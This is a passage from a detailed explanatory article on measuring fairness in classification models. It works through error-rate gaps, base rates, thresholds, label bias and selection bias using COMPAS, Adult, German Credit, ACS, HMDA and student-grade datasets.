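| False negative rate | 8 of 56 (14%) | 14 of 38 (37%) |
| Total error | 20% | 20% |

The lender treats every borrower of a given type alike, and an acceptance is equally reliable in both groups. Yet a borrower who would repay is more than twice as likely to be refused in group B. Such borrowers are at a disadvantage because their group has more people of the riskier type, and the lender cannot tell which of those people would repay. The false positive and false negative rates differ between the groups by 17 and 23 points, but false positives and false negatives counted as shares of each whole group would differ by only 6 points.

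Chouldechova's formula from the COMPAS dispute shows that this is a general problem. To derive it, start with *N* people. The number of true positives is *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR). If the positive predictive value is PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the *N* × (1 − *p*) people with a negative label gives the false positive rate:

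FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If base rates differ across groups, the other three quantities therefore cannot all be equal across groups, unless the model produces no false positives or no true positives.

For logistic regression on COMPAS, the false positive rate was 1.4 times as high for non-White defendants as for White ones. By the formula, this ratio is the product of the ratios for the three factors. The first factor was 1.5 times as high for non-White defendants because their recorded rate of re-arrest was higher. The middle factor was 0.69 times as high because predictions of re-arrest were correct more often for them (68 percent, against 59 percent for White defendants). The last factor was 1.34 times as high because the models correctly predicted re-arrest for a larger share of the non-White defendants who were re-arrested.

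This is arithmetic and does not identify a cause. A defender of the models could say that they simply reflect different rates of re-arrest, and could point out that their positive predictions were more reliable for non-White defendants. A critic could reply that a person who will not be arrested again should not face a higher risk of detention because of what others in their group do. The critic could add that the base rates come from arrests, which may themselves be unequal. The formula shows that no imperfect model can fully satisfy both sides, but it does not determine which side is right.

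### How much unfairness must there be?

Chouldechova's result concerns perfect equality, and a small departure from it might be tolerable. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, from January 2026, therefore asks how large the departures must be. It assumes that a model's scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, so that of all the people with a score of 0.7, for example, 70 percent have a positive label. It then considers three kinds of difference between two groups:

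- *C* is the difference in actual outcomes between people with the same score, averaged over all scores.
- *B*<sub>1</sub> is the difference in average scores among people with a positive label.
- *B*<sub>0</sub> is the difference in average scores among people with a negative label.

The paper proves that

*w*<sub>1</sub>*B*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>0</sub>*B*<sub>0</sub> + *C* = MSE × (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>0</sub>).

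Each weight, *w*<sub>1</sub> or *w*<sub>0</sub>, is larger when many people have the corresponding label and both groups are well represented among them. The averaging in *C* uses similar weights. MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between a person's score and their label (0 or 1). *s*<sub>1</sub> is the first group's share of the people with positive labels, and *s*<sub>0</sub> is its share of those with negative labels. The paper's term for the right-hand side is the "total unfairness budget".

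In the example with two types of borrower, the score is 0.8 for the safer type and 0.2 for the riskier type, and the mean squared error is 0.16. Group A accounts for 60 percent of those who repay (56 of 94) and 42 percent of those who do not (44 of 106). The budget is the mean squared error times the difference between these shares, 0.16 × 0.18, or about 0.03. Because a score means the same thing in both groups, *C* is zero, and the whole budget consists of unequal treatment of people with the same label. A lender who equalized the error rates without changing the mean squared error would have to make the scores mean different things in the two groups.

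The budget shrinks only if the scores become more accurate or the groups' outcomes become more alike. The paper concludes that accuracy and fairness go together, although many researchers describe a trade-off between them. They do go together for the total budget, but not always for its individual terms. The terms can be positive or negative, so a gap against one group can offset a different gap against the other, and a small budget is not evidence that every gap is small. For example, if both groups have the same base rate, the budget is zero, but the model could still be miscalibrated in one direction and have unequal average scores in the other.

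*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* tests the result on COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing, which records whether customers of a Portuguese bank opened an account after a marketing campaign. The groups are Black and White defendants in COMPAS, women and men in Adult, and age groups in the other two. In the first experiment, four types of model started with one feature and were gradually given more. As their mean squared error fell, the measured total followed the predicted line closely on all four datasets. Because the identity is a theorem, this mainly shows that its terms can be estimated well enough on data of this size, and it is no evidence about whether the datasets are fair.

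The second experiment is more informative, because no theorem determines what a particular fairness intervention will do. It tested nine methods from two standard toolkits, as well as logistic regressions trained with a penalty for unequal average scores. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another. They also tended to make predictions less accurate, which enlarged the budget. On COMPAS, penalizing the difference among people with a positive label worsened the difference among people with a negative label and reversed its direction. On some other datasets, both differences improved.

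A paper that reports only one measure can present a shift from one kind of unfairness to another as an improvement. Readers could see such a shift if the paper reported the error rates, predictive values and base rates for each group.

### When one mistake costs five times as much

The size of a gap also depends on the threshold the researcher sets for a positive prediction. Cooper and colleagues used a threshold of one half throughout, which treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. But the cost matrix in German Credit's original documentation treats accepting a bad credit risk as five times as bad as refusing a good one.

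If a model gives a borrower a probability *q* of being a good risk, the expected cost is 5 × (1 − *q*) for accepting the borrower and *q* for refusing. Accepting has the lower expected cost only if *q* is greater than 5/6, or about 83 percent. At a threshold of one half, the study's single random forests accepted about 80 percent of borrowers, including many whom a lender with these costs would refuse.

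As an invented example of how this can affect a gap, suppose a model scores 100 older and 100 younger borrowers, and its scores are exactly right for both groups. Among the older borrowers, 50 have a score of 90 percent, 30 have 70 percent and 20 have 40 percent. Among the younger borrowers, 20 have 90 percent, 50 have 70 percent and 30 have 40 percent.

| | Threshold 1/2 | Threshold 5/6 |
|---|---|---|
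| Good risks refused, older | 8 of 74 (11%) | 29 of 74 (39%) |
| Good risks refused, younger | 12 of 65 (18%) | 47 of 65 (72%) |
| Gap | 8 points | 33 points |
| Bad risks accepted, older | 14 of 26 (54%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Bad risks accepted, younger | 17 of 35 (49%) | 2 of 35 (6%) |
| Gap | 5 points | 14 points |
| Lender's total cost | 175 | 111 |

With the same model and borrowers, the higher threshold cuts the lender's cost by more than a third but quadruples the gap in how often the model refuses good risks. A higher threshold doesn't always widen the gap, which disappears if the lender accepts everyone or no one. A test at a threshold of one half doesn't show how large the gap would be at 5/6. It also doesn't show whose predictions would be arbitrary at 5/6, because the models would then disagree mostly about borrowers with scores near that threshold.

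German Credit also contains a far higher share of bad loans than the bank had. If only about 5 percent of the bank's loans were bad, a borrower with a score of 5/6 in the sample would have had about a 98 percent chance of being a good risk. A bank that applied the 5-to-1 costs to its actual customers would therefore have accepted anyone with a sample score above about 38 percent. In the invented example, it would have accepted all 200 borrowers, so correcting for how the sample was drawn reduces the gap from 33 points to zero under the same costs.

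## Do larger and newer datasets show more unfairness?

German Credit is too small to measure most gaps, and its loans date from the 1970s. Researchers have proposed several replacements, some with hundreds of times as many people. If the old benchmarks hid unfairness mainly because they were small or out of date, the replacements should show more of it. They show more in some comparisons and less in others.

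### Five tasks from the American Community Survey

Ding and colleagues built their replacement for Adult from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households each year. Answering is mandatory, so response rates are high. The table shows their five prediction tasks, using 2018 data for the whole country. The fourth column gives the accuracy of a rule that makes the same prediction for everyone, and the last gives the accuracy of a model that combines many small decision trees.

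| What the model predicts | For whom | Records | Same prediction for all | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Workers over 16 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| Public health insurance | People under 65 with incomes below $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| Same address as a year ago | People aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| Employment | People aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
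| Commute longer than 20 minutes | Workers over 16 | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

Like Adult, these tasks do not correspond to decisions institutions make about people. Ding and colleagues intend them for comparing methods, not for studying inequality itself. Some of the outcomes are also hard to predict. On the address task, the model's accuracy is only 2 percentage points higher than that of a rule that ignores the features. The model's gaps may be small because it gives nearly everyone the same prediction.

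On the income task, the model missed 33.5 percent of White high earners and 48.3 percent of Black high earners. This 14.8-point gap is larger than the 11.5-point gap for the same type of model on the reconstructed Adult data, which has about one thirtieth as many records. Ding and colleagues conclude that more data does not necessarily reduce disparities. They contrast this with face recognition, where IBM reported that a more diverse training set had cut its error rate for darker-skinned women tenfold. A good enough model can bring face recognition errors close to zero for everyone because a clear photograph usually contains enough information for a correct answer, but income data contains noise that more records cannot remove.

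The explanation is convincing, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size. Inflation made incomes above $50,000 much more common between 1994 and 2018. About 24 percent of people earned that much in 1994, compared with 37 percent of the people in the newer task. Adult also contains only about 600 Black high earners, so even a test on all of them would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The two results are good evidence that much more data did not remove the gap, but weak evidence that the gap grew.

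### The gap depends on the state

Ding and colleagues provide each task for every state and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018, a total of 255 datasets per task. They used these to test how well a result from one place or year applies to another.

When Ding and colleagues trained an income model in one state and tested it in the others, both its accuracy and its demographic parity gap between racial groups changed unpredictably. A model adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in its home state could violate it elsewhere. Results were more stable over time. A national model trained on data from 2014 became slightly less accurate by 2018, but its gap hardly changed, whether or not it had been adjusted for parity. They don't explain why time mattered less than place, but one likely reason is that incomes differ more between states than they changed in four years.

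The interventions also worked better in some states than in others. Re-encoding the data reduced the demographic parity gap by 10 percent in some states and by almost nothing in others. Setting a separate threshold for each group lowered accuracy by less than 1 percent in some states and by nearly 5 percent in others.

A researcher who pools data from the whole country has to decide whether to apply an intervention nationally or state by state. The national income model predicted a high income for White people 17.7 percentage points more often than for Black people. Separate state models, with their results combined, had a gap of 16.9 points. Re-encoding reduced the national model's gap to 16.6 points and the state models' gap to 14.0. Separate thresholds brought both gaps to within a point of zero but lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points. Parity across the country does not guarantee parity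 within each state, because a model could favor White people in some states and Black people in others. Which comparison matters depends on whether the institution using the model operates in one state or in all of them, not on the number of records.

### Newer income data, smaller gap between women and men

Cooper and colleagues used the California data for three of these tasks, with 195,665 people for income, 378,817 for employment and 138,554 for public insurance.

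The table shows error rates for single random forests, converted from shares as before, with the original Adult dataset in the first row.

| Task | Groups | False positive rates | False negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, original Adult | Women / men | 4% / 14% | 47% / 37% |
| Income, California | Women / men | 18% / 19% | 28% / 27% |
| Income, California | Non-White / White | 16% / 20% | 30% / 26% |
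| Employment, California | Women / men | 27% / 19% | 20% / 20% |
| Public insurance, California | Non-White / White | 24% / 22% | 50% / 48% |

The 10-point gap in false negative rates between women and men on the original Adult data almost disappears on the newer income data, which has more than six times as many records. The change in the label probably explains much of the drop. In California, 35 percent of women and 47 percent of men had high incomes, compared with 11 and 32 percent in Adult.

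The smaller racial gap in California does not contradict the 14.8-point gap that Ding and colleagues found nationwide. Cooper and colleagues put Black, Asian and all other non-White people into one group, so the average could hide a high error rate for one of these populations. With this many records, researchers could examine each population separately, but common software makes it easier to compare only two groups. *Where to Intervene?* restricts its tests to two groups partly because the AIF360 toolkit supports two-group comparisons for all its interventions.

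### Mortgage records show whom lenders accepted

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires many American lenders to report the applications they receive. Cooper and colleagues cleaned the more than 140 million records from 2007 to 2017 and released them with software that makes them easier to use. They tested models on 244,107 applications from New York and 576,978 from Texas, all from 2017, and concluded that the models were close to fair on this data too.

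Converting the shares into rates changes that conclusion for some groups. The table shows the average results for single logistic regressions. A false positive is an applicant the lender refused but the model would accept, and a false negative is one the lender accepted but the model would refuse.

| State | Groups | False positive rates | False negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Non-White / White | 38% / 54% | 12% / 7% |
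| New York | Hispanic / non-Hispanic | 37% / 51% | 11% / 7% |
| New York | Women / men | 49% / 51% | 8% / 8% |
| Texas | Non-White / White | 26% / 27% | 11% / 12% |
| Texas | Hispanic / non-Hispanic | 19% / 31% | 17% / 10% |
| Texas | Women / men | 23% / 29% | 13% / 11% |

In New York, 11.3 percent of non-White applicants and 11.5 percent of White applicants were false positives, but the false positive rates differ by 16 points because lenders refused a smaller share of White applicants. Chance cannot explain that gap, because the margin of error would be about 3 points even if only a tenth of the applicants in the test set were non-White.

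Voting does not remove this gap either. After super ensembling, which abstained on only about 0.5 percent of applicants, the false positive rates were still 38 and 54 percent. Switching to single random forests narrowed the gap to 6 points, with rates of 37 and 43 percent. Much of the larger gap therefore seems to come from the statistical bias of logistic regression.

The Texas results also depend on how one divides the applicants. HMDA records race and ethnicity separately, so the White group includes Hispanic applicants who gave their race as White. There is almost no gap between White and non-White applicants, but Hispanic and non-Hispanic applicants differ by 11 points in false positive rates and 7 in false negative rates.

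### Equal errors can mean equal imitation

The label in HMDA is the lender's decision, so none of these rates shows whether a model identifies people who would repay. Cooper and colleagues counted an application as granted if the lender made the loan or approved it and the applicant declined. They counted it as refused if the lender denied it or closed the file because it was incomplete. A model trained on this label learns to predict lenders' decisions, and equal error rates mean it predicts them equally well for each group.

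Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 80 in each group would repay. The lender accepts exactly those 80 in group A, but only 60 of the 80 in group B. Measured against the lender's decisions, a model that copies the lender has error rates of zero in both groups, although it refuses 20 reliable borrowers in group B. A fairer model would accept all 80 in each group, but by the same measure its false positive rate would be zero in group A and 50 percent in group B, because it accepts 20 of the 40 people the lender refused there.

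The gaps in New York are therefore hard to interpret. The model was less likely to accept non-White applicants than White ones, both among applicants lenders had refused and among those they had accepted. This could put reliable non-White borrowers at a serious disadvantage, or it could reflect financial differences that lenders took into account. The records are not enough to tell, because they do not show who repaid or whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

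Researchers can still use HMDA to compare how often lenders refused different groups, which is impossible with German Credit because it contains only borrowers whom the bank accepted. But the cleaned HMDA data exclude applicants who withdrew or had missing information, and no dataset of applications includes people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

### Five credit datasets

Other credit datasets record repayment. Giang Thi Thu, Doan and colleagues compared five public datasets, using sex as the protected attribute, in *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (2024). They trained four ordinary types of model and a range of fairness interventions on 70 percent of each dataset and tested them on the rest. The last column below shows the smallest and largest gaps between women and men in either error rate across the four ordinary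 models.

| Dataset | Label | Records used | Gaps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card applications | Approved or not | 678 | 1–10 |
| German Credit | Good or bad credit | 1,000 | 2–16 |
| Lender in Central Asia | Good or bad credit | 8,755 | 0–10 |
| Taiwan credit cards | Default or not | 30,000 | 0–5 |
| PAKDD, a 2009 data mining competition | Good or bad credit | 38,896 | 0–7 |

The largest gaps are on the three smallest datasets, as we would expect if chance produced much of them. The invalid sex column also affects the German result. The study used a single split of each dataset, so its tables do not show how much the gaps would vary with another test set.

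Even the Central Asian dataset, with 8,755 records, left only about 230 bad risks in the test set, because more than 90 percent of the customers had good credit. One model misjudged 22 percent of these bad risks, and its error rates for women and men differed by 10 percentage points. If half of the bad risks were women, the margin of error on that difference would be about 11 points. Two other models were more than 99 percent accurate on this dataset, which is unusually high for credit and suggests that some feature nearly reveals the label.

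On the PAKDD data, by contrast, the four ordinary models had a balanced accuracy between 50.6 and 52.4 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of positive cases a model gets right and the share of negative cases it gets right, so guessing would achieve 50 percent. Small gaps between groups are little evidence of fairness when a model can barely distinguish good risks from bad ones in either group.

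On PAKDD, AdaFair, a method that builds fairness into the training, had a balanced accuracy of exactly 50 percent and no gap in either error rate. A model that gives everyone the same prediction would produce these results, yet Giang Thi Thu and colleagues credit AdaFair with the best results on six of nine measures for this dataset. AdaFair was more useful on the Taiwanese data. It had the highest accuracy of all the methods there, and its gaps in the two error rates were 3 points and 1 point.

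### A million applications and few cases of fraud

*Turning the Tables* (2022) introduces the Bank Account Fraud suite, which is based on a decision that banks really make about whether to reject an account application as fraudulent. Its six datasets each have a million records generated to resemble those of a real bank. The suite reflects that fraud is rare and that applications change over time, two features that older benchmarks mostly lack.

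One dataset is the base version, and its creators deliberately altered the other five. In some, one group is much smaller, has more fraud, or has fraud that is easier to detect. In others, such a difference changes between earlier and later months. Researchers can therefore check how a method responds to a particular kind of difference, which is impossible with a single dataset with unknown flaws.

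A false positive here is an honest applicant who cannot open an account. A million records are enough to compare this error between groups very precisely, but missed fraud is harder to compare. Suppose a researcher tests a model on 200,000 applications, 1 percent of them fraudulent. If a fifth of the 2,000 fraud cases came from older applicants and the model missed half in each age group, the margin of error for the gap in miss rates would be more than 5 percentage points. With a false positive rate of 5 percent among honest applicants, the margin for the gap in that rate would be about a quarter of a point.

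### The search for a European benchmark

Most of these datasets come from outside Europe. Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, looked for a freely available dataset about Europeans, no more than 25 years old, with a good or bad outcome to predict for each person. They used a search engine that covers more than 200 fairness datasets, of which only 22 were tables with a suitable outcome. Of those 22, 14 came from the United States and three from Europe. One of the European datasets was too old, and another required permission to use.

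The only dataset left was Student Performance, which describes pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools. Legast and colleagues used the records of 649 pupils studying Portuguese and compared the results with those on Adult and COMPAS. They trained models with a method that enforces demographic parity, increasing its strength in steps from zero to the maximum.

The method reduced the gaps on Adult, but on COMPAS moderate settings widened them. Only stronger settings narrowed them again, and accuracy then fell sharply. On Student Performance, the model without intervention had almost no gap between girls and boys in positive predictions or equal opportunity, and the method never improved on it. However, Student Performance has fewer records than German Credit, so a moderate gap could easily go undetected.

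Pupils aged 18 or over received noticeably fewer positive predictions than younger ones, and even the weakest setting reduced this difference. But Legast and colleagues question whether age should count as a protected attribute here. Pupils are often older because they have failed before, and earlier failure is usually considered a legitimate basis for predicting exam results.

### Recent models on old and new data

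More accurate models are not necessarily fairer. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* tested models that are trained on many other tables and can then make predictions about a new one without further training. On 120 tasks from the American Community Survey, the versions without a fairness constraint were the most accurate and the least fair. The same was true on a group of other benchmarks that included Adult, COMPAS and German Credit.

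On those other benchmarks, one version of the paper's new method reduced three measures of unfairness by 39 to 50 percent compared with a leading model of this kind, and accuracy fell by about 5 percent. The agreement between the two collections suggests that older benchmarks can still help researchers rank methods. It is weaker evidence about how much unfairness exists, because a 40 percent reduction could be from 20 points to 12 or from 2 to 1.2.

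### What more records cannot repair

More records reduce sampling error, but when labels are mistaken, they can also make a researcher more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose label errors add 5 points to a measured gap. In a test on 30 percent of German Credit, with a margin of error of 21 points, the interval would usually still contain the true gap. In the earlier example with 300,000 loans, the margin was only 1.2 points, so the interval would almost never contain it.

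More records of accepted loans also cannot show whether the people a lender refused would have repaid. The lender could find out by accepting a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but it would lose money on any who defaulted.

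## Which kinds of unfairness would remain after averaging?

The gaps on COMPAS and Adult survived averaging, so variance cannot be their only cause. Noise and statistical bias can also produce a gap in measured error rates. Other unfairness may produce no measured gap, however good the models are, because the labels are wrong for one group or some people are missing from the data.

### What a vote does to one person's error

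The noise, statistical bias and variance terms that Chen and colleagues define for each group are averages over its people, so it is easiest to start with one person. Let *N* be the chance that the best possible prediction for this person is wrong, and *k* the share of models that make that prediction. *B* is 0 if the majority of models make it and 1 if they don't. *V* is the share of models that disagree with the majority. The person's expected error is

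(2*k* − 1)*N* + *B* ± *V*,

with a plus sign if the majority makes the best possible prediction and a minus sign if it does not.

Suppose the earlier borrower, for whom the best prediction is "will repay", has an 80 percent chance of repaying, so *N* is 0.2. If 70 of 100 models predict repayment, the expected error is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0 + 0.3, or 38 percent. A vote makes every prediction "will repay" and reduces the error to 20 percent, all of it noise. If only 30 of the 100 models predict repayment, the expected error is −0.4 × 0.2 + 1 − 0.3, or 62 percent, and a vote raises it to 80 percent.

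Averaging can therefore leave a gap if one group has more noise or more people whom most models misjudge.

### Features that are less informative for one group

Suppose each group has 100 borrowers, half of whom repay, and the bank's features divide each group into a stronger and a weaker half. In group A, 45 of the 50 stronger borrowers repay, and 5 of the 50 weaker ones do. People in group B have shorter credit histories, so the features predict repayment less well, and 35 of the stronger borrowers and 15 of the weaker ones repay. The best rule in both groups is to accept the stronger half.

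| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers refused | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Bad borrowers accepted | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Total error | 10% | 30% |

All 101 models in an ensemble could make exactly these predictions. Self-consistency would then be 1 for everyone and the ensemble would never abstain, but both error rates would still differ by 20 points between the groups. More records with the same columns would not reduce these gaps, but a new feature, such as whether people paid their rent on time, might.

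Without a new feature, the lender can close the gap only by predicting worse for group A, for instance by randomly reversing a quarter of its decisions about that group. Chen and colleagues consider such randomization unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

### One simple rule for two different patterns

Now suppose there is no noise. Group A has 800 people and group B has 200, with incomes spread evenly from 10,000 to 50,000 dollars. In group A, everyone who earns more than 30,000 repays. People in group B have lower living costs, and everyone who earns more than 20,000 repays.

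The lender's model can set only one income cutoff for everybody. Lowering the cutoff from 30,000 to 20,000 would correct 50 mistakes in group B but create 200 in group A, so training settles on 30,000. At that cutoff, the model makes no mistakes in group A but refuses 50 of the 150 reliable borrowers in group B. Different training samples would move the cutoff slightly, but averaging would bring it back to about 30,000.

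A richer model with a cutoff for each group would make no mistakes, but it needs the group as an input, or a feature such as living costs that accounts for the difference. It also has data on fewer people for each pattern. In preliminary tests, Chen and colleagues found that fitting separate models for each group increased error in both, because neither could learn from the other group's records. Removing statistical bias can therefore increase variance, especially in a dataset as small as German Credit.

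### How much would more records help on Adult?

To estimate how a gap would change with more data, Chen and colleagues trained models on samples of increasing size and fitted a curve to each group's error:

error = α*n*<sup>−β</sup> + δ,

where *n* is the number of training records. The first term shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. The constant δ consists of noise and any statistical bias that unlimited data would not remove.

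They applied this to random forests that predict income on Adult. The false negative rate was 44.8 percent for women and 38.8 percent for men, and the false positive rate was 3.3 percent for women and 11.1 percent for men. The gap in false negative rates shrank by 40 percent as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. Extrapolating the curves to unlimited data gives a gap of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates. More records might therefore remove a third of the remaining false negative gap, but none of the false positive gap. The estimate of a third is uncertain, since the margin of error for women's false negative rate alone is more than 6 points.

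The researchers also tried to estimate the noise directly. One method, which compares people with similar features, put the lowest achievable total error between 10 and 19 percent for men and between 4 and 7 percent for women. Another put it below 4 percent for men and below 3 percent for women. These results contradict each other on the amount of noise, but both are compatible with more noise for men.

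Dividing people by occupation gave a more useful clue. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41 percent of high-earning women and 16 percent of high-earning men. In other occupations, the figures were 54 percent for women and 46 percent for men. Training more models on the same columns could not have revealed this pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that more detailed job categories could help.

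The best remedy differed between datasets. When the researchers predicted book ratings from the text of reviews, errors were larger for books by women than for books by men. Judging by the curves, more reviews of books by the less represented gender could eliminate the gap. In a study of 25,879 intensive care patients, more records narrowed some gaps between ethnic groups. But among cancer patients, the error in predicting death still ranged from 12 to 30 percent across groups, so the model may need additional medical features as well as data from more patients.

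If a model matched every label in the test set, both error rates would be zero in every group. Any remaining unfairness would have to come from the labels, from who is in the data, or from how people use the predictions. Chen and colleagues set aside label errors and problems with the data's origin in their analysis.

### When the labels are wrong for one group

*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that common fairness measures assume the labels are true. It adds that researchers often acknowledge the labels may be biased but rarely measure how biased they are.

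Groups A and B each have 500 creditworthy people. The bank records all 500 in group A as creditworthy, and the model approves 450 of them, or 90 percent. In group B, the bank records only 400 of the 500 as creditworthy.

| Creditworthy people in group B | Number | Approved by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as creditworthy | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| Recorded as not creditworthy | 100 | 20 (20%) |
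| All | 500 | 380 (76%) |

The researcher sees only the first row and reports a true positive rate of 90 percent in both groups, but the real rate in group B is 76 percent. The false positive rates also do little to reveal the gap. If the model approves 50 of 500 people who are not creditworthy in each group, the measured rate is 10 percent in group A (50 of 500) and 12 percent in group B (70 of 600).

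The example assumes that the bank's mistakes are related to people's features. Perhaps the 100 misrecorded people live in a neighborhood that the bank's staff distrust, so the model learns to refuse people from there. If the mistakes were unrelated to the features, these 100 people would resemble the other 400, and a model that approved 90 percent of the 400 would approve about 90 percent of the 100. The real true positive rate would then be 90 percent in both groups, but the researcher would count the 90 approvals of misrecorded people as false positives and report a false positive rate of 23 percent in group B. A fair model would look unfair, as in the earlier example of arrests, and voting would not correct the result in either case.

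By contrast, a benchmark can reveal unfairness caused by errors in a feature. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet et al., 2025) gives the example of a lender who measures job stability by days worked in the past three years, which puts women who took maternity leave at a disadvantage. If the lender's repayment labels are correct, this disadvantage can appear as a gap in error rates.

### When people are missing from the data

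Selection bias can mislead a researcher even if every label is correct. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) study the unfairness that remains when someone equalizes error rates among the people in a dataset and then applies the model to everyone. They call this "residual unfairness".

Suppose again that each group has 500 creditworthy applicants, of whom 300 have long credit histories and 200 have short ones. In the past, the bank accepted all 500 in group A. In group B, it accepted the 300 with long histories but only 50 of those with short ones. In both groups, a new model approves 280 of every 300 people with long histories and 60 percent of those with short ones.

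| Creditworthy people approved | Group A | Group B, same rule | Group B, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among past borrowers | 400 of 500 (80%) | 310 of 350 (89%) | 280 of 350 (80%) |
| Among all applicants | 400 of 500 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 340 of 500 (68%) |

The model treats the groups equally, but it appears to favor group B because the bank's earlier strictness left mostly strong applicants from that group in the dataset. A researcher who wants equal true positive rates would therefore adopt a stricter rule for group B, approving 260 of the 300 people with long histories and 40 percent of those with short ones. This rule would remove the measured gap but create a real gap of 12 points, to the disadvantage of the group the bank had already treated more harshly.

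Kallus and Zhou prove that this happens under fairly general conditions and illustrate it with 100,000 simulated loan applicants. They gave the lender the best possible scores for the available features, so neither averaging nor a richer model could have improved the scores. When they equalized the groups' true positive rates among past borrowers at any level from 58 to 95 percent, the disadvantaged group still had a lower true positive rate among all applicants.

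They also studied the New York police's practice of stopping and searching pedestrians. They trained a model on records of stops to predict who would not be carrying a weapon, and adjusted it so that, among those stopped, it would target 11 percent of innocent people in every racial group. When they estimated the rates for the city's population, the figure remained 11 percent for White people but rose to 14 percent for Black people, 15 percent for Black Hispanic people and 20 percent for White Hispanic people. These are estimates because nobody searched the people whom the police did not stop. The estimates depend on the assumption that people of the same race in the same precinct are otherwise similar whether or not the police stopped them.

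The method behind these estimates gives more weight to the kinds of people who are underrepresented in the data. In the loan example, each past borrower in group B with a short history stands for four applicants. The weighted true positive rate under the stricter rule is

(260 + 4 × 20)/(300 + 4 × 50) = 68 percent,

which is the real rate. The correction works only if the researcher knows the features of the people who are missing, and if the bank's past choices depended on nothing relevant outside those features. Researchers cannot make it from German Credit alone, which leaves out the refused applicants.

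### Students with two labels

A dataset with both a biased label and a more accurate one lets researchers check how misleading the biased label is. Lenders and Calders (2022) present one of the few such datasets based on real people in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*. It combines school records, which include exam results, with volunteers' predictions of the students' grades from short profiles. The researchers expected stereotypes about lazy or immature boys to influence these predictions.

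*Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) describes the procedure in more detail. Each participant ranked eight students based on eight facts about each, such as sex and study time. Some participants first saw examples or statistics suggesting that boys do worse. Lenders then created the biased label by changing the two lowest-ranked students in each set to "fail" and the two highest-ranked to "pass".

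| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 361 of 428 (84%) | 346 of 428 (81%) |
| Biased label is "pass" | 324 of 428 (76%) | 248 of 428 (58%) |
| Passed, but biased label is "fail" | 54 of 361 (15%) | 105 of 346 (30%) |
| Failed, but biased label is "pass" | 17 of 67 (25%) | 7 of 82 (9%) |

A model that reproduced the biased labels perfectly would show no gap in either error rate when tested on those labels. When tested on the exam results, it would fail 15 percent of the girls who passed and 30 percent of the boys who passed, a gap of 15 percentage points with a margin of error of about 6 points.

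Prejudice does not explain all of the wrong labels. Only 17 percent of the students failed, so changing two in every eight to "fail" would produce many errors even if the participants were unprejudiced. The evidence of bias is therefore the difference between girls and boys.

The mistakes were also related to the students' features, as in the first version of the bank example. Of the 159 students who passed but were labeled "fail", 94 were among the 272 who studied less than two hours. In that subgroup, the participants' rankings led to this mistake for 36 percent of the boys and 32 percent of the girls. Much of the overall gap therefore arose because twice as many boys as girls reported studying so little. Researchers who simulate label bias by switching labels at random within a group will miss this pattern.

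Lenders's experiment tested four fairness interventions on models trained with the biased labels. One changes some of the training labels, and another repeatedly adjusts how much each mistake counts. Both narrowed the gap between the shares of boys and girls predicted to pass. They looked effective on the biased labels, but they predicted the real exam results less accurately than models with no intervention. They predicted that more boys would pass, but didn't reliably pick the boys who had passed. A third method, which looks for unfair labels by comparing similar people from different groups, did better, especially with logistic regression.

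*Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification* (2021) reports a similar problem in tests with increasing amounts of label bias. Two fairness methods had smaller gaps than methods designed for mislabeled data, but were worse at predicting the correct labels because they often changed predictions in the wrong direction.

In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) tested ten interventions on the same students, training neural networks on the biased labels with five random splits of the data. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against those labels but more accurate when measured against the exam results. This more hopeful finding suggests that the familiar trade-off between fairness and accuracy can come from measuring accuracy against unfair labels.

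The two studies differ on whether interventions improve accuracy on the real results, possibly because they used different models and interventions. Both found that the methods that look best on biased labels may not be the best on accurate ones, which matters more for benchmarks than their disagreement. Defrance and colleagues even found that methods with a better trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the exam results.

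This evidence comes from only 856 students, of whom 149 failed, so a test set with a fifth of the data would contain about 30 who failed. The exam results are also fair only in a limited sense. Every student took the exam, but Lenders points out that some may have had private lessons that others could not afford.

### Can a dataset reveal which bias it contains?

Researchers seldom have a second label, but the two kinds of bias may produce different patterns in the first one. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) derives these patterns from two assumptions. The first is that in a fair world, people with the same features would have the same chance of a positive label, whatever their group. The second is that the bias depends only on a person's group and true label.

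Suppose that a person's true chance of a positive label is *p*. If someone records a share *u* of positive labels correctly and wrongly upgrades a share *v* of negative ones, the recorded chance is

*up* + *v*(1 − *p*).

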